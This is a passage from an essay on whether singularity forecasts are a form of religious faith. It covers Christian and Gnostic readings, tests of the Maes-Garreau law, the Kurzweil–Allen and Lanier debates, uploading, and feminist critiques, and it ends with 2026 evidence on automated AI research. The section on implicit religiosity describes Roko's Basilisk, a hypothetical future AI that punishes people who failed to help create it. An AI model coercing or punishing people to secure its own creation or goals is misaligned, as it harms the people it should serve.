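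Hughes proposes a third kind of origin in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He argues that people in many cultures have wanted to transform their bodies and societies, and that before the Enlightenment they could express this wish only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practices. On this account, Christianity and transhumanism resemble each other because they answer the same wish, even if neither borrowed from the other.

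These positions predict different things. If singularity writers borrowed directly, their books should contain details that make sense only as leftovers from Christian teaching. If the cause is a common human wish, similar hopes should appear in cultures that had little contact with Christianity. They do, for instance among the Chinese emperors who took elixirs of immortality. If the source is faith in progress, the hopes should have features that the apocalypses lack, such as smooth curves, gradual improvement and no judge. Kurzweil's writing has all of these, so Krüger's account explains it best. That account explains the talk of gods and resurrection less well, and at least some borrowing of language seems undeniable there.

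Behind this dispute is an older one about whether the modern belief in progress comes from Christianity. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that it is Christian hope with God removed. If so, Kurzweil inherited his eschatology indirectly, through the belief in progress, and Geraci and Krüger are describing the same Christian inheritance, one at an earlier stage than the other. Hans Blumenberg answered in the 1960s that people came to expect progress because sciences such as astronomy had accumulated knowledge over generations, which would explain the belief without a religious origin.

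### Implicit religion and the algorithm

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, is less concerned with where AI futurism came from. She studied new religious movements before turning to AI. Religious Studies Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2020) describes her first book, a study of the Indigo Children, a New Age group that uses the language of both evolution and spirituality, much as Kurzweil does. She calls the relation between AI and religion "entanglements", a term that allows for influence in both directions.

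Sea of Faith Network's *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* distinguishes implicit religiosity, such as talking about AI as though it were a god, from the explicit religiosity of people who build belief systems around a coming superintelligence. Its main example of the implicit kind is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the LessWrong site about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What if AI and religion had a converging relationship* compares the Basilisk to both divine judgement and Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are so high. The Basilisk would be the judge that theologians find missing from the singularity, but it would not punish a murderer who had helped to build it.

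Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, doubts the common argument that AI has simply filled a space that God left empty. The argument assumes that modern societies have become steadily less religious, which many sociologists dispute, and it treats religion as a response to need, leaving out desire, culture and beauty. She agrees with Geraci that apocalyptic culture has shaped the debate about dangerous AI. She makes this point against the religion scholar Randall Reed, who argues that a superintelligence might have godlike power and so be a real danger. Both could be right, since a fear shaped by apocalyptic culture may still be about a real danger.

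The same article examines 181 tweets, posted between 2014 and 2019, that used the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". Some came from musicians and video makers whose work had suddenly found an audience. The most popular repeated a remark by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had given him a good day's work. Another person loved the phrase, explaining, "It's like peace be with you in non religious tech speak." These people talked about software as if it handed out grace, without needing a theory of the singularity. Singler finds it hard to tell parody, metaphor and real belief apart in the tweets.

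## The charge that singularity forecasts rest on faith

Singler often couldn't tell whether people who called software a god meant it. Critics who accuse singularity writers of faith usually have no doubt that the writers are sincere, but think they lack evidence.

The case for the charge has four premises:

1. Believers expect the singularity within their own lifetimes, so they are predicting what they want to happen.
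2. They read trend lines as destiny.
3. They assume that the mind is software, which a computer could run as well as a brain can.
4. They treat future technology as magic that will do whatever they need.

Some of these premises, if true, would weaken only the forecast of powerful AI, and others only the further hope that it will save people from death.

### Predictions that come true just in time

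*Wired* editor Kevin Kelly had remarked that utopian futures always seem to arrive before the forecaster dies, and in 2007 he turned the remark into a hypothesis. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines its title term as the latest date on which a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person making it. Kelly's proposed law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that date.

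He named it after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had written about singularity believers, and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Maes had noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to download their brains into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted each predicted date against the year in which the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched every time. But Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so nobody can check the result.

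Kelly charted singularity predictions himself. Half of them placed the event before the predictor's death, assuming that the predictor lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because few people live to 100, and even with that assumption half the predictors would die before the date they gave. Kelly also admitted that he had not tested the law on many other kinds of prediction.

Several founders of singularity thought forecast dates that fell late in their own expected lifetimes. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was 84 when it ended. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, the two dates he forecast. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been in his mid-eighties in 2030, the end of his forecast range. Yudkowsky's early forecast of 2025 is an exception, since he was about 46 that year. Four people are too few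 to establish a general pattern.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. For 55 of the dated predictions, he and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and they calculated the gap between the expected death and the predicted arrival of AI.

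If Maes was right, the gaps between the predicted dates and the forecasters' expected deaths should have clustered around zero. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala reported that only 12 of the 55 gaps, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero. If the gaps had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 9 would have fallen in that range.

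A later analysis by AI Impacts used a different method and reached the same conclusion. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, which left 65 predictions. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people, and the correlation between age and the predicted wait would be close to −1. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

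Both tests concern human-level AI, though, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that if people make these predictions because they want to avoid death, the effect should be stronger for events that might prevent it, such as uploading or the singularity. Maes was looking at predictions of uploading. So the tests clear people who forecast human-level AI of this bias, but people who predict uploading or the singularity may still have it.

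Armstrong and Sotala did find another bias. Of the predictions they studied, 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check during the predictor's career. The experts also appear to have known no more than the amateurs. Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, which had an interest in the subject, but an organisation preparing for advanced AI would hardly have wanted this result.

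AI Impacts found that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates for AI roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. People who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up, so public statements make AI seem closer than most researchers think.

Even a perfect fit to Kelly's law would not show that the predictions were false. Kelly offers an explanation that has little to do with wishful thinking. He suggests that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before it. A forecaster's hopes are a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't show whether the forecast is right.

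### Trend lines read as destiny

Kurzweil himself offers a trend as evidence, the exponential growth of computing. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) explains why he expects it to continue when individual technologies reach their limits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress, then very fast progress, then a plateau. As it nears the plateau, people look harder for a replacement, which begins its own S-curve. He counts five such technologies in twentieth-century computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Together they form one long exponential curve, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

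*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim, based on this law, that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" instead of a hundred. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first decade contains 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The sum is correct, but nobody has defined a year of progress. Engineers can count how many calculations a dollar buys, but nobody can count how many calculations are equivalent to the discovery of penicillin.

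Extrapolations of this kind are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong believers in the transformation, who think it inevitable, from weak ones, who think it likely. They cite Nick Bostrom as an example of the weak position. He says that the transformation will happen only if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible, and he thinks that both conditions will probably hold but that neither can be guaranteed. This is an ordinary forecast, which may be wrong. Kurzweil takes the strong position, tracing his law back to the Big Bang and calling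 the singularity our "destiny". That can reasonably be called faith, because no graphs of the past could establish it.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, made the best-known objection to the curves in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and his co-author, the computer scientist Mark Greaves, accept that a singularity might happen one day but expect it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument in steps:

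1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain will take too long, because each thing scientists learn shows them that the next level is more complicated. Allen and Greaves call this the complexity brake.
4. Copying a brain needs much of the same understanding, since a scan does not show how the parts behave.
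5. Research on building AI from scratch is far from the goal and isn't speeding up.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their analogy for the fourth step. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how everything works together.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, and had cited only an essay from 2001. Allen had also said that laws like Kurzweil's work until they don't. Kurzweil answered that many scientific laws describe regularities in huge numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to predict. He thought that individual inventions were likewise unpredictable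 but that the overall pace of technology was not.

The analogy works for progress that comes from many people doing a lot of hard work. Armstrong and Sotala call such progress "grind" and give Moore's law as the extreme example. They contrast it with "insight", such as the new idea needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Trends in computing power can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if AI needs no more insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that people who argued from Moore's law to AI often didn't show this.

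Allen's argument has a similar gap. AI Impacts observes that he offers no measure of progress in brain science or AI, and that calling progress "slow" and the goal "far" isn't enough to estimate a date. Neither man could settle the matter in 2011 because neither had data on the progress they disagreed about.

### Is the mind software?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to invent virtual reality, had raised the software problem eleven years earlier in *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in September 2000. In it he attacks a set of interlocking beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience either doesn't exist or doesn't matter. They also think that faster hardware will improve the quality of software.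 These beliefs lead them to an eschatology in which computers soon take over life and matter.

Lanier accepts computing as a metaphor for the mind but objects to treating it as the only one. He compares the difference to the gap "between humble science and dogmatic religion", in a passage reprinted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008). At the end of the essay he accuses the totalists of believing in "historical predestination", as followers of some of the worst political ideologies have done.

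Lanier's practical argument is that software does not improve as hardware does. Large programs are brittle and hard to change, and in his experience some of them responded more slowly in 2000 than they had fifteen years before. Kurzweil replied that speech-recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary had cost $5,000 in 1985, and that $50 now bought a much more accurate program with a 100,000-word vocabulary. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. With that estimate Kurzweil concedes a good deal to Lanier, since over 24 years it gives a 16-fold improvement in programming and a 16-million-fold improvement in hardware.

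Kurzweil therefore proposed to copy the software from the brain. He expected detailed models of all its several hundred regions within thirty years, by 2031. He thought this was manageable because the human genome, once the repetitions are removed, holds only about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. The genome does show that a short set of instructions can grow a brain, but the growth takes place inside a living body and then requires years of experience. The genome's short length is also little help to researchers who can't interpret it. Kurzweil himself estimated that the brain's connections hold a million times as much information as the genome.

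John Horgan's "The Consciousness Conundrum" (2008), the sceptical piece in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report, is about the difficulty of uploading a mind. Neuroscientists can record brain cells firing, but they have not cracked the "neural code", the rules by which the firing becomes a perception, a memory or an intention. Uploading a mind would require reading that code, or at least copying it without losing anything that matters. Horgan, who quotes MacLeod's joke, concludes that the singularity is a religious vision and an escape from problems such as poverty and climate change that engineers could be helping to solve.

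His argument is much stronger against uploading than against powerful AI. A machine can play chess or prove a theorem without using the brain's code, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and it can do so whether or not it has any experiences. Kurzweil concedes that no test can detect experiences, and says this leaves a role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion". Someone who hopes to survive as a program must therefore assume that the mind is software, but a forecast of powerful machines does not require that assumption.

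### Nanotechnology and other miracles

Kurzweil's plans for the body depend on nanotechnology, in particular swarms of tiny robots that would repair cells and connect the brain to computers. The idea owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler, who in the 1980s and 1990s described molecular machines with rigid gears and bearings that could build almost anything atom by atom.

The physicist Richard Jones explains why nanoscale machines are harder to build than they sound in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture" (2008), from the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. Water molecules constantly batter anything that small, surfaces stick to each other, and parts that would be stiff at a larger scale bend and wobble, so a gearbox that works on a workbench may not work at a millionth of the size. Living cells are full of molecular machines, but these are soft and use the battering to move and assemble themselves.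 Drexler's supporters often cite cells as proof that nanotechnology is possible. Jones replies that cells prove only that their own kind of nanotechnology is possible, which is very different from Drexler's gears.

Jones does not claim to have shown that Drexler's machines are impossible. But a believer who answers each difficulty by saying that a superintelligence will solve it is treating technology as magic. The same answer could be given for a time machine, so it isn't evidence for any invention. It becomes an argument only if someone shows that the laws of physics allow the invention and that intelligence is all that is missing.

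Charles Stross doubts that people would want some of these inventions. In his 2011 blog post "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", he first argues that human intelligence evolved to keep a human body alive, and that people want tools that understand what they mean and don't need machines with desires of their own. A machine that was a person would also cause legal trouble, because switching it off might be murder. Second, he doesn't rule out uploading, but expects fierce religious opposition to anything that contradicted the idea of an immortal soul. Finally, he criticizes the suggestion that we already live in a simulation, which he thinks can't be tested. He admits that he can't prove any of these things impossible, and says only that he finds them unlikely.

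The first of these arguments has only partly held up. AI companies have mostly tried to build useful assistants, as he expected. But several have also made general AI their stated goal, and a machine doesn't need human desires to be more capable than a human.

### Aaronson's middle position

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks both sides have been too sure of themselves. In an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepted that people might build superintelligent AI and upload their brains within a century. But he thought this less likely than many nerds supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) concedes to the critics that the dates may be "wildly off", and adds that we know so little about such a future that our attempts to prepare for it could backfire.

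Aaronson, however, calls the singularitarians "the scientific conservatives" and their opponents the radicals on the question of what the laws of physics could ultimately allow. Most scientists already think of the brain as a physical machine. If it is one, critics must explain why a sufficiently good technology couldn't copy what it does onto another machine. Aaronson calls it a "lazy cop-out position" to keep repeating that the idea is crazy and weird.

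Aaronson does suggest one possible explanation. Quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, so if tiny quantum details in the brain affect a person's decisions, no scanner could gather everything needed to predict that person without disturbing the brain. Aaronson remains sceptical of the idea, and says it would be refuted if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators. It would also apply only to copying a particular person, so a new artificial mind could still be as clever as physics allows.

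Some critics still use the short version of the charge. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* for an April 2024 profile of the company that the whole rhetoric of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is about creating God". He said he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI. This is a fair comment on how some of his competitors talk, but it fails as an argument because whether anyone can build a machine that does any job a person can do is an engineering question, and an atheist can consistently believe in such a machine.

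### What measured progress has overtaken

Scepticism about the engineering used to be the majority view. Markoff (2016) reported in the same newspaper that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Kelly, too, moved from doubting the dates to calling the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth without evidence, in a later essay introduced by the Long Now Foundation's *The AI Cargo Cult*.

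There is now a good deal of evidence about AI capabilities, though not about whether a singularity is inevitable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR was treating estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks were no longer long enough. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reported that the best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark had risen from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, on a corrected set of problems.

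This undermines the fifth step of Allen's argument. He thought building AI from scratch was stuck, but it turned out to be the faster route. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data without waiting for neuroscientists to understand the brain. Kurzweil was closer on the speed of progress, and he had mentioned neural networks to Lanier as a way around brittle software, but he had expected AI designs to draw much more on the brain. Allen could still be right about 2045, since these tests cover only part of what people can do.

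For fast progress to become an intelligence explosion, in Yudkowsky's terms, each improvement has to set off more than one further improvement of similar size. Sources from September 2026 disagree about how close that is. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic reported that month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Exame (September 2026), in "Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years,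 says study", described a paper by more than twenty researchers. Some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, have AI automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

The companies' figures need some caution. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and OpenAI decided for itself that its research intern met the definition it had written. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers ("Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

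The overall trend also shows no obvious explosion yet. Ramez Naam's "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026) finds little improvement on the real research tasks that OpenAI uses as a test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were already strongly speeding up its own improvement through research, the yearly gain should be growing. But models have led a large share of the work at Anthropic for only a few months, so it may be too early for the effect to appear.

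Whichever side is right, the dispute is no longer about faith, because the forecasts can be tested. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders will be able to see whether its models then improve faster than before.

### The forecast of salvation

None of this evidence bears directly on the promise that people will escape death. Even if someone is 90 per cent sure that powerful AI is coming, that promise depends on three more things: that the AI can find a way to upload people or stop them ageing, that it or its owners will offer this to everyone, and that whoever emerges will still be the same person. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four is about 11 per cent. Other people will choose different odds, but every added condition that isn't certain lowers the total.

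The technical step is far behind AI. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. And a wiring diagram corresponds only to the anatomy in Allen and Greaves's bird analogy.

The step about personal identity may not be testable at all, for the same reason that the button in Moravec's surgery can't test it. Immortality is at least partly testable, because somebody would first have to live longer than anyone has. The longest well-documented human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

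## Gnostic and feminist criticism of the wish to leave the body

Critics from literary studies, feminist theory, philosophy and theology would object to uploading even if a surgeon like Moravec's performed it successfully, because they think that people who want to become programs hold bodies in contempt. They think this contempt is much older than computers. Some trace it to the ancient Gnostics, others to medieval monks or to Descartes.

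### Hayles and the roboticist's dream

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) calls Moravec's account of the operation "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She wondered how a man of his obvious intelligence could believe that a mind can leave its body, and why anyone would expect the mind to be the same afterwards in a completely different medium. She then noticed similar ideas elsewhere. In the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener had proposed that telegraphing a human being was possible in theory, and the crew of *Star Trek* travelled in much the same way. She spent six years working out how the idea had come to seem natural, or in her phrase, how information lost its body.

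Her history centers on Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories who gave information a mathematical definition in 1948. In his theory, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a sender picks one of eight equally likely messages, it carries three bits, whether the messages are love letters or train times and whether it travels by wire or on paper. Shannon deliberately left out of the definition both what a message means and what physically carries it, so his theorems hold for any medium.

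Donald MacKay, a British researcher, proposed defining information instead by the change a message makes in the receiver's mind. That would have kept meaning in the theory, but nobody at the time could measure a state of mind, and Shannon's version became the standard. Shannon often warned that it applied only to certain technical problems, but others applied it more broadly. At a series of conferences funded by the Josiah Macy Foundation, Shannon, Wiener and others worked out cybernetics, a theory of communication and control that covered animals, people and machines. The participants came to see people mainly as processors of information. If a person is a pattern, and a pattern can move from a wire to a page, it seems to follow that a person can move from a brain to a computer.

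Hayles finds a similar step in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. She compares the game to a magic trick in which the audience accepts the important assumption before the trick seems to start. Because the judge can't see the bodies, intelligence has already been defined as something that typed symbols can show in full. She thinks Moravec's operation goes further, because it requires a machine to become a person rather than only think like one.

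Hayles's main philosophical point is that information always needs a medium, and that people who forget this mistake an abstraction for the underlying reality. The point is true, but Moravec can accept it. He agrees that a mind must run on some kind of matter and claims only that more than one kind will do, just as the same three bits can be carried by a wire or written on a page. To refute him, Hayles needs the stronger claim that a mind is not the sort of pattern that can survive a change of medium.

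She argues that the body carries a long evolutionary history, which shapes how people think and act and which intelligent machines do not share. In a later interview, Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, she gives everyday examples. People don't have to think about how to sit in a chair or lift a fork, because older, nonconscious processes control these actions, using the senses and even signals from the gut. People are conscious only of what these processes pass on. So a program that copied only the conscious part of a person would leave out most of what makes that part work.

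A defender of uploading could answer that engineers should simulate the gut as well. This makes the project much harder, and it is not obvious where the simulation could stop, since a gut needs food and a person needs other people. Hayles has no proof that this reply must fail, but she has a much better case against the view that the brain alone would be enough.

Hayles argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their bodies, so in a sense they have always been posthuman. She admires the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on large ships, where sailors, charts and instruments together find the ship's position. In her view, electronic tools can extend what an embodied person is aware of without replacing the body. She dreams of a posthuman who uses these technologies, accepts being mortal and knows that human life depends on a complicated material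 world.

Hayles even finds Moravec old-fashioned. The patient in his story is the independent individual of liberal philosophy, who *has* a body but doesn't identify with it, and decides to exchange it for something better. Feminists had long complained that this supposedly universal individual was in practice a white European man, since only a man whose body never counted against him could think it irrelevant. Moravec extends that man's privileges to include living forever. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles, calls what she resists the "Moravecian rapture of disembodiment".

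Hayles's alternative may have a harder time finding followers. *Katherine Hayles on Posthumanism* (2010), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, takes her side and doesn't expect Moravec's scenario to happen, but predicts that it will remain more appealing than hers. That seems right, since his scenario offers an escape from death, while Hayles offers a better understanding of it.

### Haraway's cyborg, which has no heaven to go to

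Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist who trained as a biologist, had already described joining people to machines without promising salvation. *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985, reprinted 2016) presents the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as a creature "outside salvation history". In the Christian version of that history, people lose an original wholeness and God restores it. Haraway's cyborg never had that wholeness. It isn't made of mud, so it would not recognise the Garden of Eden and can't dream of returning to dust, and it doesn't expect its maker to save it.

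Kurzweil also imagines a future full of cyborgs, but his are part of a story that ends with the universe "waking up". The difference lies in the story told about the technology, so two people could have the same implant and give it opposite meanings.

Haraway knew that cyborgs came out of military research and capitalism, but she hoped they would be unfaithful to those origins. She also describes a cyborg she dislikes, "a man in space", who is the end point of the Western wish for a self that depends on nobody. An uploaded mind heading for the stars closely fits that description. "A Cyborg Manifesto" also mentions people such a mind would prefer to forget, including the women in Asia who make the chips.

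In the interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (Gane, 2006), Haraway supported Hayles's insistence that information is always material. But she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because people looking forward to the next stage of evolution through "transhumanist techno-enhancement" could too easily take it over.

Haraway was still making the argument in January 2026, in Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, "Oddkin" & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*. She rejected both going back to nature, which she called a "barely secularized" return to Eden, and "being blissed out of the complexities of history in some kind of techno apocalypse". She asked people to look at what data centres do to the land and how much energy they need. This adds to the older debate about uploading, since an uploaded mind would live in such a building and would die if the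 power stayed off for good. "I'm not post-human, I'm compost," she said, meaning that people are made of many species living and dying together.

Haraway offers a different ideal but no argument that would oblige a dying person to adopt it. She says that people's job is to make the present more livable and that she has little sympathy with thinking about the future, though someone with six months to live might reasonably want to think about it.

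### Monks, physicists and the god they had in mind

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traces the particular appeal to engineers of leaving the body to a change in medieval Christianity. Early Christians had mostly thought the practical crafts had nothing to do with salvation. From the ninth century, some monks began to teach that these crafts were a remnant of Adam's original perfection, and that practising them could help people recover his likeness to God. Noble follows this belief through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI, where he thinks the goal became an immortal mind free of the flesh.

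In Noble's account, the project was male from the start because Adam was perfect before Eve arrived. His earlier book, *A World Without Women* (1992), argues that Western science developed in the culture of a celibate clergy and kept its habits. University history gives this argument some support. Most fellows of Oxford and Cambridge colleges had to stay unmarried until late in the nineteenth century, and the universities that trained Europe's scholars excluded women for even longer.

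But many steps separate the monks from Moravec, and most of the engineers in between also had ordinary reasons for their work, such as money and war. The monks also wanted to regain the perfection of Adam, who had a body. Noble's history therefore explains why so few of the engineers were women better than it explains why some of the men wanted to become software. He is right that the people who wanted this were mostly men, as Pattie Maes noticed among her own colleagues. Yet women have also wanted technology to free them from biology. The feminist Shulamith Firestone argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that artificial wombs should release women from pregnancy, and the influence of monks is unlikely to explain her view.

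The British philosopher Mary Midgley was more interested in the feelings behind such hopes than in their historical origins. *Science as Salvation* (1992), which grew out of her Gifford Lectures, examines what eminent scientists have written about the distant future, including J. D. Bernal's suggestion that humanity might end up as scattered atoms communicating by radiation and perhaps finally turn into light. Midgley rightly points out that physics gives no reason to want this. She thinks the wish comes from fantasies of power and a dislike of being an animal that depends on other animals, and that readers mistake it for science because a scientist wrote it. Her explanation of the wish is hard to prove because it infers the writers' feelings from their prose.

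In *Representations of the Post/Human* (2002), the British theologian Elaine Graham notes that transhumanists admire being all-powerful, all-knowing, invulnerable and free of the body, and treat these as the obvious meaning of "divine". Christians also believe in a God who was born, got tired and died, so a person who wants to be more like God could conclude that she should spend more time with the sick. Graham also objects to the end of Haraway's manifesto, where Haraway says she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. In Graham's view, this leaves technology on one side and religion and nature on the other, the sort of division Haraway had set out to remove.

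### The Gnostic comparison as an argument

Many critics call the wish to leave the body Gnostic. Gnosticism is a label for ancient religious currents that saw matter as a prison and salvation as the spirit's escape through secret knowledge. The writer Erik Davis popularized the comparison in *TechGnosis* (1998), where he suggested that the mathematical world inside a computer had become a scientific version of Plato's higher reality behind the visible one. In a review of Hayles on his website, Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy*, he highlights the story of how information came to look abstract and almost transcendent. The German critic Hartmut Böhme went further and called Minsky and Moravec Gnostics, for whom the earth is a scrap heap they can sacrifice with a light heart.

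Put as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. The Gnostics thought that matter was a prison, and uploaders think that the body is.
2. The Gnostics thought that the true self was a divine spark that did not belong in matter, and uploaders think that it is a pattern that does not belong to any particular matter.
3. In both cases knowledge sets the self free.
4. In both cases only the few who have the knowledge escape.
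5. So uploading repeats the Gnostics' contempt for the body and the world.

*The Disappearing Human* (2017), an article in the journal *Religions*, makes a milder version of the argument. It compares transhumanism to Gnosticism because both seek freedom from nature's limits. In response, it argues that consciousness arises from the body's interaction with its surroundings, a view similar to Hayles's.

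The Gnostic comparison fits badly with the joke about the rapture, because Christians and Gnostics disagreed about whether the body would be saved. In the second century Irenaeus, the bishop of Lyon, defended the resurrection of the flesh against teachers who expected only the spirit to be saved. Darby's believers also leave the earth with their bodies. A critic can call uploading a disguised Christian hope or a Gnostic one, but the more Gnostic it is, the less it resembles the rapture. The Christian defence of the body helps to explain why theologians are among the firmest opponents of uploading. Burdett and Leung (2023) criticise transhumanist ideas of information and draw on Thomas Aquinas to propose an alternative that does more justice to the physical world. Aquinas thought that the soul gives the body its form, and that a soul without its body is not the whole person.

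### Krüger's objection

Krüger (2005) gives the strictest reply to the Gnostic reading in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*. He complains that many of the philosophers who called Moravec a Gnostic cited Moravec's name without looking at his ideas. One based a theory of the esoteric nature of virtual reality on a remark by David Zeltzer, an MIT scientist, who called it the Holy Grail of computer science. By Krüger's account, Zeltzer meant that probably nobody would ever achieve it.

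According to Krüger, the ancient Gnostics believed in a good, unknown god and thought that one or more evil beings had made the visible world. They saw the human mind as a piece of the good god stuck in a body, which it had to leave to be reunited with him. They therefore despised bodily acts, above all sex.

Almost none of this applies to the four writers Krüger examines, Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. They think that a human being is a material machine without a soul. They don't believe that a wicked god made the world or that a better world exists outside it, and Moravec and Tipler expect their descendants to build the higher state out of ordinary matter. They want to replace the body because it processes information too slowly. Krüger compares the body to a vinyl record after the arrival of the compact disc. The record is obsolete but not evil, and people still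 want to keep its recordings. He concludes that the writers' reasoning is utilitarian.

The heavens they imagine also include bodily life. Uploaded people will eat, touch one another and change their looks at will. Tipler says that anyone who wants sex after the resurrection will have it, that a man could meet the most beautiful woman whose existence is logically possible, and that love unreturned on earth will be returned. Moravec imagines sex without disease, unwanted pregnancy or jealous lovers. These pleasures would have appalled a Gnostic. Krüger sums up their wish as bodily life without a body, rather than a mind without one.

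This refutes the first two steps of the argument as a description of what these men believe. The third step still holds, but it is nearly trivial, because doctors and plumbers also use knowledge to free people from trouble. The fourth depends on who could afford the operation. Płoszczyniec's Polish article *Transhumanizm jako gnoza* (2023) nevertheless defends the label and presents transhumanism as a modern gnosis based on science. It draws on Nick Bostrom, John Harris and Julian Huxley as well as Kurzweil. Harris and Huxley wrote mainly about improving people, so "gnosis" has to cover much more here than a hatred of flesh.

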